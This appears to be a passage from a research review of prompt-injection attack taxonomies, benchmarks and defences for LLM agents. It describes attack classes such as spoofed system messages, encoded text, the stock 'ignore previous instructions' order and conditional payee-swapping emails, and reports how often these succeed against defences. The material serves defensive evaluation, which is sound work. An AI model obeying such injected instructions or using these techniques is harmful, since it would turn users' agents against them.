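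They started with STRIDE, an established scheme of six threats: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They found three main trust boundaries in OpenClaw: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core passes work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts outside resources over the network. At each boundary they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition.

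They then adapted the six threats to their audit, which only reads source code. They dropped denial of service because such an audit cannot observe a program running out of resources, but kept cases where the fault is visible in the code, such as a missing size limit. They also dropped repudiation because it concerns the integrity of logs. They split tampering in two because text that corrupts a prompt and data that corrupts a command pass through different components and appear as different code patterns. This left five categories: prompt handling, tool and skill execution, permission and isolation, network and communication, and authentication and authorisation.

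An auditor checks a fault against the five categories in a fixed order and assigns it to the first one whose missing safeguard matches. For example, a program may copy untrusted text from a web request into a log. The text comes from outside, as in a prompt-handling fault, but the repair belongs where the program writes the log, so the fault counts under network and communication. Each fault gets one label, which identifies where a developer should make the repair.

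There is some evidence that the categories help auditors find real faults. Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote search rules for each category, then tested them on 217 OpenClaw security advisories collected after the rules were final. With one analysis tool, their rules found 66.8% of the faults and the tool's standard rules found 21.7%. With another tool, the figures were 75.1% and 13.8%. But the researchers had also based their diagram on OpenClaw, and a trial on live code produced many warnings that needed checking by hand.

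The scheme omits anything that depends on the model's judgement. If the code correctly marks a malicious email as untrusted before passing it to the model, and the model obeys it anyway, the program has none of the faults that these five categories describe. This may be the most important case for someone testing a defence against injection.

### How PIAtlas derives its six classes

Damianakis and Psounis base their attack classes on the model instead of the software. They hold the attacker's request fixed, for example that an email assistant should send some meeting notes to an outside address, and ask what else in the injected text the attacker could change to make the model comply. To answer this, they use a simplified account in which a model handles an instruction by making a series of six decisions. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected text, and each part defines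 one attack class.

| Decision | Part of the text | Class | What an attacker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Its legibility | Obfuscation | Encode, translate or reword it |
| Attribute it to a source | Its apparent source | Structural Spoofing | Format it like a system message or a tool result |
| Recognise an instruction and rank it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction Manipulation | Cancel earlier instructions or add a step to the task |
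| Weigh the reasons for complying | The reason to comply | Social Engineering | Claim authority, consent or urgency |
| Judge the request in its situation | The situation | Scenario Framing | Give the model a persona or set the request in a fiction |
| Choose the form of the response | The form of the response | Output Coercion | Dictate the opening words or forbid a refusal |

Each class also exploits a particular property of the model and has a type of defence that addresses it. Structural Spoofing, for example, exploits the model's learned trust in the format of a conversation, and developers can counter it by separating trusted text from untrusted text more strictly. The six classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis require a technique to be visible in the text, so that an annotator can assign it without guessing the attacker's intent.

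The attack classes are deliberately defined without regard to how the text reaches the model (such as through an email, a web page, a tool description or the agent's memory), the attacker's goal, or the search method used to find the text. An attack that a program found by trying millions of strings gets the same class as an identical attack that a person typed. Poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned memories get no classes of their own because they are new channels for familiar constructions, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues give each a class.

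Leaving these out means the taxonomy does not need a new class whenever agents acquire a new kind of tool. But it also means an attack set could cover all six classes with nothing but emails asking for money. Damianakis and Psounis also acknowledge that delivery was the decisive trick in many of the publicly disclosed incidents they examined.

PIAtlas also excludes jailbreaks that only try to get a model to produce forbidden content. By its definition, an injection has to override a developer's or user's instructions, so a harmful request sent to a model with no such instructions does not qualify. Cisco abandoned this distinction after finding it too difficult to apply. PIAtlas can keep the distinction partly because it classifies whole datasets rather than individual attacks. This lets some jailbreaks through, including 20 of the 24 templates from one dataset.

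### When PIAtlas would gain or lose a class

Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a "heuristic approximation" and set out when they would change it. They would add a class only if it met all four of these conditions:

- It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
- It cannot become a technique within an existing class without changing how it works.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
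- A type of defence distinct from those for the existing classes targets it.

A candidate that fails either of the first two conditions becomes a technique or sub-technique. They would merge two classes if models turned out to read both parts of the text in a single decision, or if every technique in one class could move to the other without changing how it works. They concede that merging Social Engineering with Scenario Framing would still make sense, but would lose the distinction between giving the model a reason and changing its situation.

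Stating the rules in advance makes it harder to adjust the taxonomy to suit a result. But the last two conditions for adding a class depend on more than how attacks work. An attack that used a new mechanism but appeared in only one paper would not get a class until two more sources described it and someone devised a distinct defence against it. These conditions are sensible for keeping the vocabulary stable, but testers would particularly want to see an attack with no known defence shown as a gap.

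### Whether the classes are disjoint

Damianakis and Psounis describe their classes as disjoint and apply them to pieces of an attack. An annotator looks for the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts and gives that stretch a class. The whole attack carries the classes of all its pieces, so many attacks have two or more. Damianakis and Psounis compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table but a molecule contains several elements.

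The claim holds up fairly well for individual pieces, largely because detailed rules separate neighbouring classes. Claiming authority in prose is Social Engineering, but claiming it through a fake system tag is Structural Spoofing. Arguing that the model should not refuse is Social Engineering, while simply forbidding a refusal is Output Coercion. Damianakis and Psounis allow one exception: Obfuscation can share text with another class, since encoding a sentence changes how readable it is but not what it means.

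The Instruction Manipulation category does little to distinguish one whole attack from another, because nearly every attack includes it. Every injection contains an instruction of some kind, and a bare command with no other features falls into this category by default. An attack set is therefore very unlikely to lack examples of it. The category does not overlap with the others when the parts of an attack are classified separately.

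It is also unclear whether classes that are separate in the text are separate in the model. Damianakis and Psounis say that the six decisions describe behaviour, not architecture, and their rule for merging classes allows that a model might make two of them at once. Even if annotators reliably tell a fake tag from a claim in prose, that does not show that the model processes the two differently, or that a defence against one would fail against the other.

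Because attacks combine classes, a test set can cover every class and still leave most combinations untested. Six classes allow 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, or 32 if Instruction Manipulation is always present, but six attacks could be enough to cover every class. The untested combinations matter because a filter that detects fake tags and a filter that detects encoded text might each miss an encoded fake tag.

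### AgentSafeEvo's six types

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also use six top-level categories in *AgentSafeEvo*, but they chose them differently and for another purpose. AgentSafeEvo is a training method in which one model learns to construct attacks while another learns to resist them. The researchers needed varied attacks to start the training, so they produced 10,310 across the six categories and their thirteen subtypes.

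| Type | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Unauthorised tool call; manipulated response; manipulated parameters |
| Indirect prompt injection | Unauthorised tool call; manipulated response |
| Tool-description injection | Overstated capability; overinterpreted result; unsafe configuration |
| Misinformation | Malicious tool chosen; incorrect parameters; action without verification |
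| Harmful tool execution | Concrete harmful action |
| User-query jailbreak | Social engineering |

Wang, Wen and colleagues briefly argue that because an agent's attack surface spans prompt processing, tool selection and the execution of actions, the types should capture broad mechanisms across it. However, they separate the types by several different criteria. Direct, indirect and tool-description injection differ in where the text enters. Misinformation differs from injection in that the text contains a false claim instead of an instruction. Harmful tool execution depends on both the user's aim and what happens in the run, because they assign it only if some action advances the harmful objective.

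The subtypes also leave a gap, because manipulated parameters appear under direct injection but not under indirect injection. Suppose a user asks her assistant to pay a bill, and an email contains a hidden instruction to change the payee. The attack is indirect and alters a tool call the user wanted, so no subtype of indirect injection fits it exactly. Li and colleagues set apart 85 AgentDojo cases of this kind when testing ToolFence.

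Such irregularities may not matter much for training, as long as the attacks are varied. They would matter more if someone used the thirteen subtypes to measure the coverage of an attack set. Wang, Wen and colleagues base their main safety results on four public benchmarks rather than on their own categories.

### One attack under both schemes

The two schemes have little in common, as the malicious email shows. Suppose its text sits inside a tag that makes it look like a notice to the model, is worded as if the user wrote it, and requests a transfer. AgentDojo contains an attack built this way. The table shows how each scheme classifies the email and three variations of it.

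| Version of the attack | PIAtlas | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|
| The email as described | Structural Spoofing, Social Engineering, Instruction Manipulation | Indirect prompt injection |
| The same email with its text encoded | The same three, plus Obfuscation | Indirect prompt injection |
| The same text, typed into the user's prompt | The same three | Direct prompt injection |
| An email that only states, falsely, that a builder has a new bank account | Probably outside the taxonomy | Misinformation |

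Encoding the text changes only its PIAtlas classes, and moving it to the user's prompt changes only its AgentSafeEvo type. The false bank details are a standard type of attack in AgentSafeEvo, but PIAtlas has no obvious place for them, because it defines an injection as text that the model treats as an instruction. Here the model would treat a false statement as a fact.

Social engineering, a class in PIAtlas and a subtype in AgentSafeEvo, is the closest match between the schemes, but the match is only partial. AgentSafeEvo uses the label when the user applies the pressure, while PIAtlas uses it for the same pressure from any source. An attack set that fills all six categories in one scheme could therefore leave several empty in the other.

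### Other sets of six

It is hard to find a clear example of a defence paper that takes six attack classes whole from an independent taxonomy. Some test categories come directly from the defence being tested. *Parallax* (2026) places a separate check between an agent's reasoning and its actions. One of its nine attack categories consists of five cases meant to reach the check's third tier. An outsider would not have drawn up that category, but it is a reasonable way to test the tier.

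In ToolFence, Li and colleagues average their main results over six injection strategies, several of which come from earlier work. These include a template from InjecAgent and a strategy from AgentDojo that exploits knowledge of the available tools. The other four place the instruction directly in the text, tell the model to ignore previous instructions, present the instruction as important, or impersonate a system message.

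These six strategies cover much less of PIAtlas than their number suggests. The direct instruction, the order to ignore previous instructions and the appeal to importance all belong to Instruction Manipulation. Impersonating a system message is Structural Spoofing if the attacker does it through formatting. As Li and colleagues describe them, none of the six relies on encoded text, an invented scenario or a forced form of response. Independent sourcing keeps the strategies from being tailored to ToolFence, but it does not make them diverse.

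*ToolHazard* (2026), which generates environments for testing agents, sorts attacks into six categories according to how the attacker's request is wrapped. They include a well-known template that stresses the importance of the message, a wrapper that spreads the attack over several turns, and one aimed at the agent's choice of tool. The most basic wrapper succeeded in only 1.18% of cases against GPT-5 and 3.53% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wrapper aimed at tool selection succeeded in 59.14% of cases against GPT-5 and 32.56% against Gemini, while one that targets the agent's reasoning criteria succeeded in 44.96% against GPT-5 and 63.20% against Gemini. If a tester included only one of these last two categories, the choice would determine which model looked safer.

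## How a taxonomy is checked, and what it shows about existing attack sets

The choice of categories can change which of two models looks safer, so testers need to check a taxonomy before using it to judge an attack set. They can ask whether it has written rules for borderline attacks, whether different people applying those rules choose the same labels, and how it handles an attack that fits several categories. They can also ask whether conclusions based on it still hold when someone merges or splits categories, and whether a new attack could disprove its claim to be complete.

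The benchmarking consortium MLCommons has set part of such a standard for jailbreaks. The taxonomy behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* groups attacks by how they work and assigns them to categories by deterministic rules. It keeps the attack separate from the hazard, which is the kind of harmful output the attacker wants, so testers can combine any attack with any hazard. The benchmark uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and runs each request both plainly and inside an attack to measure the attack's effect. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for requests inside an attack.

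These requirements would also suit a taxonomy of attacks on agents, but the MLCommons categories cover only text that a user types in a single turn, and the benchmark excludes agents and tools. Outsiders also cannot check how MLCommons labelled its attacks, because it keeps the attack set secret. MLCommons implemented twelve attacks but left one, which relied on content framing and deception, out of the figures because of a limitation in its evaluator. An attack set can therefore include a type of attack that doesn't count towards the reported result, which is another thing to check for.

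### Rules for borderline attacks

Damianakis and Psounis have annotators check the six PIAtlas classes in a fixed order. Annotators first decode any hidden text so that they can read the instruction they are classifying. They then look for Structural Spoofing, Output Coercion, Scenario Framing and Social Engineering, and leave Instruction Manipulation, the default class, until last. Short rules separate classes that are easy to confuse.

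| What the injected text does | Class |
|---|---|
| Fakes something the assistant has already said | Structural Spoofing |
| Dictates what the assistant says next | Output Coercion |
| Gives the model a persona | Scenario Framing |
| Claims that its human writer holds some role | Social Engineering |
| Asks the model to translate the attacker's request | Instruction Manipulation |
| States the attacker's request in another language | Obfuscation |

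*Talk is (Not) Cheap* distinguishes bypassing a model's safety training from hijacking a system by what makes the attack succeed. An attack is a bypass if it succeeds as soon as the model outputs harmful text, such as malware source code, and a hijacking if it succeeds only when the model does something, such as running the code. The distinction is useful because bypasses need content filters and hijackings need access controls.

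Labels also need to stay the same when an agent behaves differently from one run to the next, so *The Devil is in the Context* labels attacks by what they are meant to do. An attack designed to leave the user's task intact keeps that label even if a weak agent fails the task. The paper marks a label as unknown when a benchmark does not supply the information needed to assign it. AgentDojo, for example, does not specify which sources the agent's system trusts.

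Even detailed rules leave room for judgement. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injection asks for a different transfer whose description would reveal which music service the user subscribes to. *The Devil is in the Context* labels attacks by whether they are on the same topic as the user's task. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled this one as on the same topic because both involve a payment, but the human labeller disagreed because the payments serve different purposes. The written rule supports the human label, since a shared mechanism does not make the topic the same, but a reader could easily make the model's mistake.

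### Whether annotators agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of attacks to which two annotators give the same label. This share can be high by luck, especially when there are few classes, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 attacks into two classes, and each puts half in each class. If they sorted at random, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

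The same 80% agreement can also be worse than chance. If both people put 90% of the attacks in one class and 10% in the other, they would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and kappa would be −0.11. This matters for injection attacks because some classes are far more common than others.

For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, two experts independently reviewed the labels a language model had proposed for 115 attacks. They chose the same one of 507 detailed types for 70.4% of the attacks (a kappa of 0.70, close to the raw figure because chance agreement is near zero with so many types). Their choices fell in the same one of 24 broader cells for 86.1% (a kappa of 0.84). One expert accepted 92% of the model's labels and the other accepted 72%. Starting from the same suggestions probably raised their agreement.

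Their disagreements were also concentrated in particular categories. They put 6 of 15 information-disclosure attacks and 4 of 15 service-disruption attacks in different cells. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the same cell as the first for 80.5% of 200 attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis report annotator agreement on PIAtlas as a micro-F1 score rather than a kappa, because an attack can have several classes. The score is twice the number of labels that two annotators share, divided by the total number of labels they assign, so it is 1 when their labels are identical. If one annotator gives an attack three classes and the other gives it two of the same three, the score is (2 × 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.80.

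| Comparison | Records | Classes | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the labelling model, one record at a time | 64 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| The same model given eight records at a time, against one at a time | 64 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| The labelling model against the first author | 300 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The labelling model, Claude Opus 5.5, also had to quote the words that justified each label, and over 99.5% of its quotations appear verbatim in the attack. The first author, Damianakis, labelled his 300 records without seeing the model's labels or the source of each attack.

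These scores are high, but micro-F1 doesn't correct for chance, and Instruction Manipulation applies to nearly every attack. Based on the published class shares, someone who labelled every benchmark attack in the study "Instruction Manipulation" without reading any of them would score about 0.68. Damianakis, the only human in the comparison, also helped devise the taxonomy. The comparison shows that a model can reproduce his reading of the rules, but not that two outsiders would reach the same reading. He and Psounis acknowledge that a single annotator cannot establish how well annotators agree.

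They also checked the taxonomy without annotators. They instructed an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to represent how each attack is built, then automatically grouped similar attacks and compared the groups with the PIAtlas labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups scored 0.51, while grouping attacks by their source benchmark scored 0.40. Pairs of attacks built with the same techniques fell in the same group 98% of the time when they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different benchmarks, compared with 15% for random pairs. The groups therefore depend heavily on each benchmark's wording. This may be a limitation of the encoder, but the check still gives the taxonomy only modest support.

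### Whether a new attack could refute the taxonomy

PIAtlas's claim to be complete is worth testing because an attack that works by changing a part of the text outside its six classes would count against it. Damianakis and Psounis tested it against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and found none that required a seventh class. They matched 779 to at least one of the six classes and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route.

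This is real evidence, because the search could have found a counterexample, but the test was lenient. A category could count against PIAtlas only if it described how an attack is built, and Damianakis and Psounis themselves decided which categories did. They could therefore have put a category that didn't fit PIAtlas among the 709 they excluded.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* checks its taxonomy against an independent survey. Only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in the survey were in the paper's own collection, but the taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18 because papers in the collection had discussed them. A separate check found a weakness in the automated extraction. An expert read 13 papers by hand and found 85 attacks, of which the extraction had caught 76. All nine it missed were lesser-known, so the method is most likely to miss the unusual attacks that would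 show that a category is missing.

*The Devil is in the Context* does not claim that its taxonomy is complete. It adds a dimension only if the existing ones cannot express it and if it changes something about defence, such as what a defence must observe or where it must intervene. A new kind of attack could therefore extend the taxonomy but not refute it. Showing that a dimension makes no difference to any defence would refute that dimension.

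### Benchmarks against the published literature

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* uses its taxonomy to find which published kinds of attack the public benchmarks leave out. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers in a security database, then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 distinct groups. One well-known method, GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, appeared under 29 names.

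They sorted the attacks into 507 types, of which 106 are placeholders they added for attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned. They then arranged the types in a matrix. The four rows are the attacker's targets, adapted from STRIDE, and the six columns group attacks by the layer of defence they get past. "Cross-modal" attacks, for example, use images or audio to get past safeguards designed for text. The table gives the number of types in each cell and marks the cells that each of three benchmarks covers: the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A).

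| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safety training | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Extracting information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%, and three more jailbreak benchmarks add none. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, so a team that tests on both covers no more of the matrix than a team that tests on one. HarmBench shares no cells with either. The researchers describe all three main benchmarks as having no cells in common, which is incorrect for InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

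One of those two cells, extracting information through indirect injection, has no attack types in the taxonomy built from 932 papers, even though InjecAgent alone has 544 cases that attempt it. The researchers call this a gap in their collection of papers, but it may instead result from their rule about actions. An agent usually has to call a tool to send data to an attacker, and under that rule, this would count as hijacking. The two human experts disagreed about this boundary for an attack that extracts documents from a database.

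The 25% figure also depends on how finely the matrix is divided.

| Way of counting | Share covered |
|---|---|
| All 24 cells | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Leaving out two cells that HarmBench covers only partly | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Merging all the columns, so that only targets count | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Merging all the rows, so that only techniques count | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Counting attack types instead of cells | 409 of 507 (81%) |

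The empty row and the empty column stay empty under all these changes, because no benchmark tests attacks that disrupt a service or attacks on a model's internals. These two gaps are therefore more reliable findings than the percentage.

To fill the first gap, benchmarks would need to measure token use, cost and delay. One published attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving the right answer. Another cut a service's throughput to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. A benchmark that checks only whether an answer is harmful would record both as failed attacks.

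### Benchmarks against what attackers tried

The attacks in the literature are those researchers chose to publish, and they may differ from what an attacker would write against a working defence. The LLMail-Inject contest provides some evidence about this. Contestants wrote emails to try to make a simulated email assistant take an action its user had not requested. Several defences protected the assistant, including classifiers that looked for injections, a method of marking untrusted text, and a language model acting as a judge. Contestants could revise their emails and try again, and they produced 208,095 distinct attacks.

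Damianakis and Psounis compared a sample of these attacks with existing benchmarks. They collected 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled 8,663 of them. Each labelled record is a template, meaning an attack without its specific request. Thirteen benchmarks supplied 4,663 templates, and 4,000 were a random sample from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. The table gives the percentage of templates that contain each class.

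| Class | All 13 benchmarks (4,663) | Agent Security Bench (2,000) | InjecAgent (105) | AgentDojo (36) | LLMail-Inject (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Structural Spoofing | 35 | 40 | 20 | 94 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 69 |
| Social Engineering | 29 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 67 |
| Scenario Framing | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Output Coercion | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

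The three agent benchmarks each cover two to four of the six classes, counting a class only if at least 5% of templates contain it. None contains a Scenario Framing template. The number of cases in an attack set is a poor guide to its variety. AgentDojo has the fewest templates of the three but covers the most classes, while Agent Security Bench's 2,000 templates consist of the same 400 tool names in a few different wrappers.

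The contestants used disguise much more than the benchmarks do. Obfuscation appears in 69% of the contestants' templates but only 5% of the benchmarks', and Structural Spoofing is about twice as common in the contestants' templates. Most existing taxonomies don't help testers notice the second difference. Of 29 earlier schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in detail, only eight have a category for spoofed structure, and those eight don't include NIST's taxonomy or OWASP's entry on prompt injection.

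Part of the contrast comes from how the benchmarks are pooled. Agent Security Bench supplies 43% of the benchmark templates and contains no Obfuscation or Social Engineering. Without it, the share of templates with Social Engineering rises from 29% to roughly 52%, much closer to the contestants' 67%. The share with Obfuscation rises only from 5% to about 9%, so the difference in Obfuscation remains large.

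The sample also includes what contestants tried whether or not it worked, and only about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted to LLMail-Inject and a similar contest achieved their goal. Many contestants may have disguised their text because the assistant had classifiers to detect suspicious wording. They would have less reason to do so against a gate that checks payments against a list of payees. LLMail-Inject is therefore good evidence that benchmark attacks differ from those people write against a live defence, but weaker evidence of the mix of attacks another defence would face. Damianakis and Psounis say that other researchers should repeat the comparison on other contests.

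### Rerunning defences on neglected cases

*The Devil is in the Context* includes a small experiment that shows whether filling a gap would change a defence's score, which neither of the previous two studies does. The paper's taxonomy has nine questions, each with two possible answers.

| Question | One answer | The other, less often tested |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | No | Yes |
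| Is the attack in one input or several? | One | Several |
| Can the user see the text? | Yes | No |
| Can a person understand it without decoding or translating it? | Yes | No |
| Does it act only under some condition? | No | Yes |
| Is it meant to change the agent's memory or settings? | No | Yes |
| Is it on the topic of the user's task? | No | Yes |
| What does it try to change? | Which actions the agent takes | Only the details or output of an authorised action |
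| Does it let the user's task succeed? | No | Yes |

The nine questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, too many to expect a benchmark to cover, so the researchers looked at pairs of answers. There are 36 ways to choose two questions and four combinations of answers for each, which makes 144 pairs. The researchers annotated nine benchmarks and found that 19 of the 144 pairs (13%) appeared in none of them. Fifteen of the missing pairs combine two less-tested answers, out of 36 such pairs (42%).

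The researchers classify LLMail-Inject by its four attack scenarios rather than its 208,095 individual attacks, because the scenarios determine the attacker's goal. This classification leaves out most of the variety in wording that Damianakis and Psounis found. Attacks in a set can have few distinct goals but be worded in many ways, so a coverage figure means little without both the taxonomy and the unit being counted.

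Some gaps are much easier to fill than others. Testers can encode an existing attack in a few seconds, but testing attacks on an agent's memory requires an environment with memory and more than one session. For their experiment, the researchers chose three properties they could add without changing the environment. They randomly picked one attack for each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace suite. A language model then rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, matched the topic of the user's task, and targeted only the details or output of an authorised action.

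In such an attack on the payment assistant, an invoice might contain a false instruction to send the money to a different account, which applies only if the user asks to pay that invoice. Checking which tools the assistant uses would not detect the attack, because the user did ask for a payment.

The researchers ran the original and rewritten cases on GPT-5.6-Luna, without a defence and with four defences. They also tested Meta SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. None of the original attacks succeeded against any of the six setups.

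| Setup | Rewritten attacks that succeeded | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task masked | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier that looks for injections | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| PromptArmor, a language model that removes injections | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
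| Meta SecAlign-70B | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |

The original cases could not distinguish between these defences or show that any of them helped, but the rewritten cases suggest that some help more than others. MELON's result is consistent with how it works. It looks for actions that the agent takes both with and without the user's request, since the request can't have caused those. An attack that depends on the request may do nothing when the request is masked, so MELON would find no matching action.

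CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of users' tasks with it. PromptArmor let through two more attacks than CaMeL, but the agent completed 90% of the tasks. DeBERTa had the same attack success rate as PromptArmor, but the agent completed only 40% of the tasks.

The differences between defences are less certain than they look in the table, because each case is worth 2.5 percentage points. MELON's result is one case worse than no defence, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 32% for 7 successes in 40 cases and about 3% to 20% for 3 in 40, so the two overlap considerably.

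The rise from 0 to 7 successes without a defence is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it resisted all 40 original attacks, and a model chosen for a perfect score on one set will tend to do worse on another. The experiment also changed three properties at once and had no control group of attacks that the language model reworded without changing those properties. It shows that a model can resist the AgentDojo attacks and still be vulnerable to others, but it doesn't show which property made those other attacks work.

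The researchers turn their taxonomy into a reporting checklist for three groups. Benchmark authors should report which categories and combinations they test, what they left out on purpose, and what nobody can determine from their data. Defence authors should separate the categories they tested from those they claim to stop, and name the combinations that are out of scope. Developers who use a defence should describe the attacks their system faces in the same terms, so that they can compare those attacks with the defence's report.

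### Whether a missing category matters

The category counts in all three studies don't measure risk. A missing cell might contain an attack that nobody would bother to try, or one that would do little harm. If *p* is the probability of a type of attack and *h* is the harm it would do, the share of the risk that an attack set covers is the sum of *p* × *h* over the types it includes, divided by the same sum over all types. This can be very different from the share of types covered.

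For example, suppose one of six attack types accounts for 75% of the expected harm and the other five account for 5% each. A set that includes only those five covers 83% of the types but 25% of the expected harm, while a set that includes only the most harmful type covers 17% of the types but 75% of the expected harm.

A version of this objection applies to *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. The benchmarks cover about 80% of its taxonomy when coverage is counted by attack type. The paper rightly rejects that figure, because the number of types in a cell reflects how much attention researchers have paid to that cell. But its own figure of 25% has a similar problem, because it weights all 24 cells equally and there is no reason to think they are equally dangerous.

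To do better, testers would need estimates of *p* and *h*, and the available evidence conflicts. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found Obfuscation in only one, or two if they counted a documented variant. In the LLMail-Inject competition, 69% of the attacks used Obfuscation. Testers would therefore give it a low priority if they relied on the incidents and a high priority if they relied on the competition. Neither is a fair sample, because the incidents are few and mostly involve systems connected to tools, and the contestants were working against one particular group of defences.

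Even with better samples, past frequencies would be an unreliable guide, because attackers respond to defences. An attack can be rare today because easier ones still work, and if developers test and block only the common types, attackers have a reason to switch to the others.

The count of missing categories is still useful because it shows where a block rate provides no evidence. If an attack set contains no attacks on memory, its block rate would be the same whether the defence stopped all such attacks or none, however likely they are. A team that considers them unlikely can explain why, so that readers can judge its reasons instead of assuming that the block rate covers everything.

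Details of the system can settle some of these questions without estimating probabilities, as they did for the coding agent with no long-term memory. An attacker who can only send emails cannot alter a model's internal activations, which rules out much of the "model internals" column for the payment assistant. But every token the assistant uses costs money, and an email could give it a task that runs for hours. The row for disrupting a service is therefore relevant to the assistant's owner, even though none of the six benchmarks in the audit would test it.

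## How a defence becomes fitted to its own attack set

A defence can end up missing the same kinds of attack that its attack set leaves out. Developers usually run their tests many times while they build, and they change the defence in response to the results. If none of the test emails for a payment assistant contains encoded text, the results give the developers no reason to handle encoded text and will not show that the defence fails to handle it.

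Machine learning has a similar problem called overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. A defence made of handwritten rules can overfit too, because people can fit rules to examples just as closely.

### Patching, training, tuning and choosing

Suppose a team runs 200 attacks against a gate and 12 succeed. The developers read the 12 cases, write a rule to stop each one and run the same 200 attacks again. The ASR falls from 6% to 0%. This shows that the new rules stop the attacks they were written for, but how much safer the gate has become depends on how general the rules are. A rule that blocks a single account number might stop only one attack, while a rule that blocks payments to any account the user has never paid would stop many attacks that nobody has written yet. Both rules could improve the score on the old test by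 the same amount.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives an example of rules that are too narrow. It describes a gate that checks each command, file operation or network request an agent proposes, then allows it, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it to a human for review. Besides 170 general rules, Yang wrote four that match made-up web addresses in the test cases, such as attacker.com. These four rules raise the share of correct verdicts on a 300-case test from 95.0% to 97.0%. Real attackers are unlikely to use such addresses, so the extra two points would mean almost no added protection in practice. Yang keeps the four rules in a separate file and reports 95.0% as the headline result.

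A team that trains a model to resist injection can overfit it to the templates used to generate the training attacks. The team may produce thousands of examples by putting different requests into a few templates, such as a fake system message followed by a demand. If it shuffles the examples and sets some aside for testing, every test example will share a template with training examples, so the model can pass by recognising the template even though it never saw the test examples in training. To find out whether the model has learned anything more general, the team has to keep a whole family of related attacks, called a held-out family, out of all building and tuning.

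Tuning a defence on the test set also fits it to that set. Many detectors give each text a score and block those above a threshold that the developers choose. If the developers choose it after seeing the scores on the test set, they will pick the value that best separates those particular attacks from those particular ordinary messages, and part of that separation will be luck. The effect is small when they set one threshold on a large test set, but it grows when they also use the test results to choose between prompts, models and versions of the code.

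Holding out test cases prevents a defence from being fitted to them only in the choices made without them. Yang divides the 300 AgentTrust cases into 204 for development and 96 for testing, and states that the 96 test cases played no role in setting the thresholds. But all 300 guided the writing of the rules, and most of the verdicts come from the rules.

Developers who choose a counting method after seeing the results can easily pick the one that suits their defence, just as they could with a threshold. A later study, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), compares AgentTrust's rules with language models that judge the same actions. One of these judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if referral counts as stopping them and 9.8% if it does not. Either count can be right, depending on whether the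 system has a human reviewer. Yang reports both and found that switching between them reversed five conclusions.

A defence can also fit its tests without any repeated testing. A team typically starts with a list of threats, builds a check for each one, and then writes test cases from the same list, so a threat missing from the list has no check and no test. A strict freeze does not solve this problem, and neither do fresh cases, because the team will write them from the same list.

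A defence's own tests can even omit attacks that it was designed to catch. AgentTrust includes a component for detecting attacks spread over several steps, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it away. When Yang switched this component off, the results on two test sets totalling 930 cases did not change, because every case consists of a single action.

### Two reasons why an outside set gives a higher ASR

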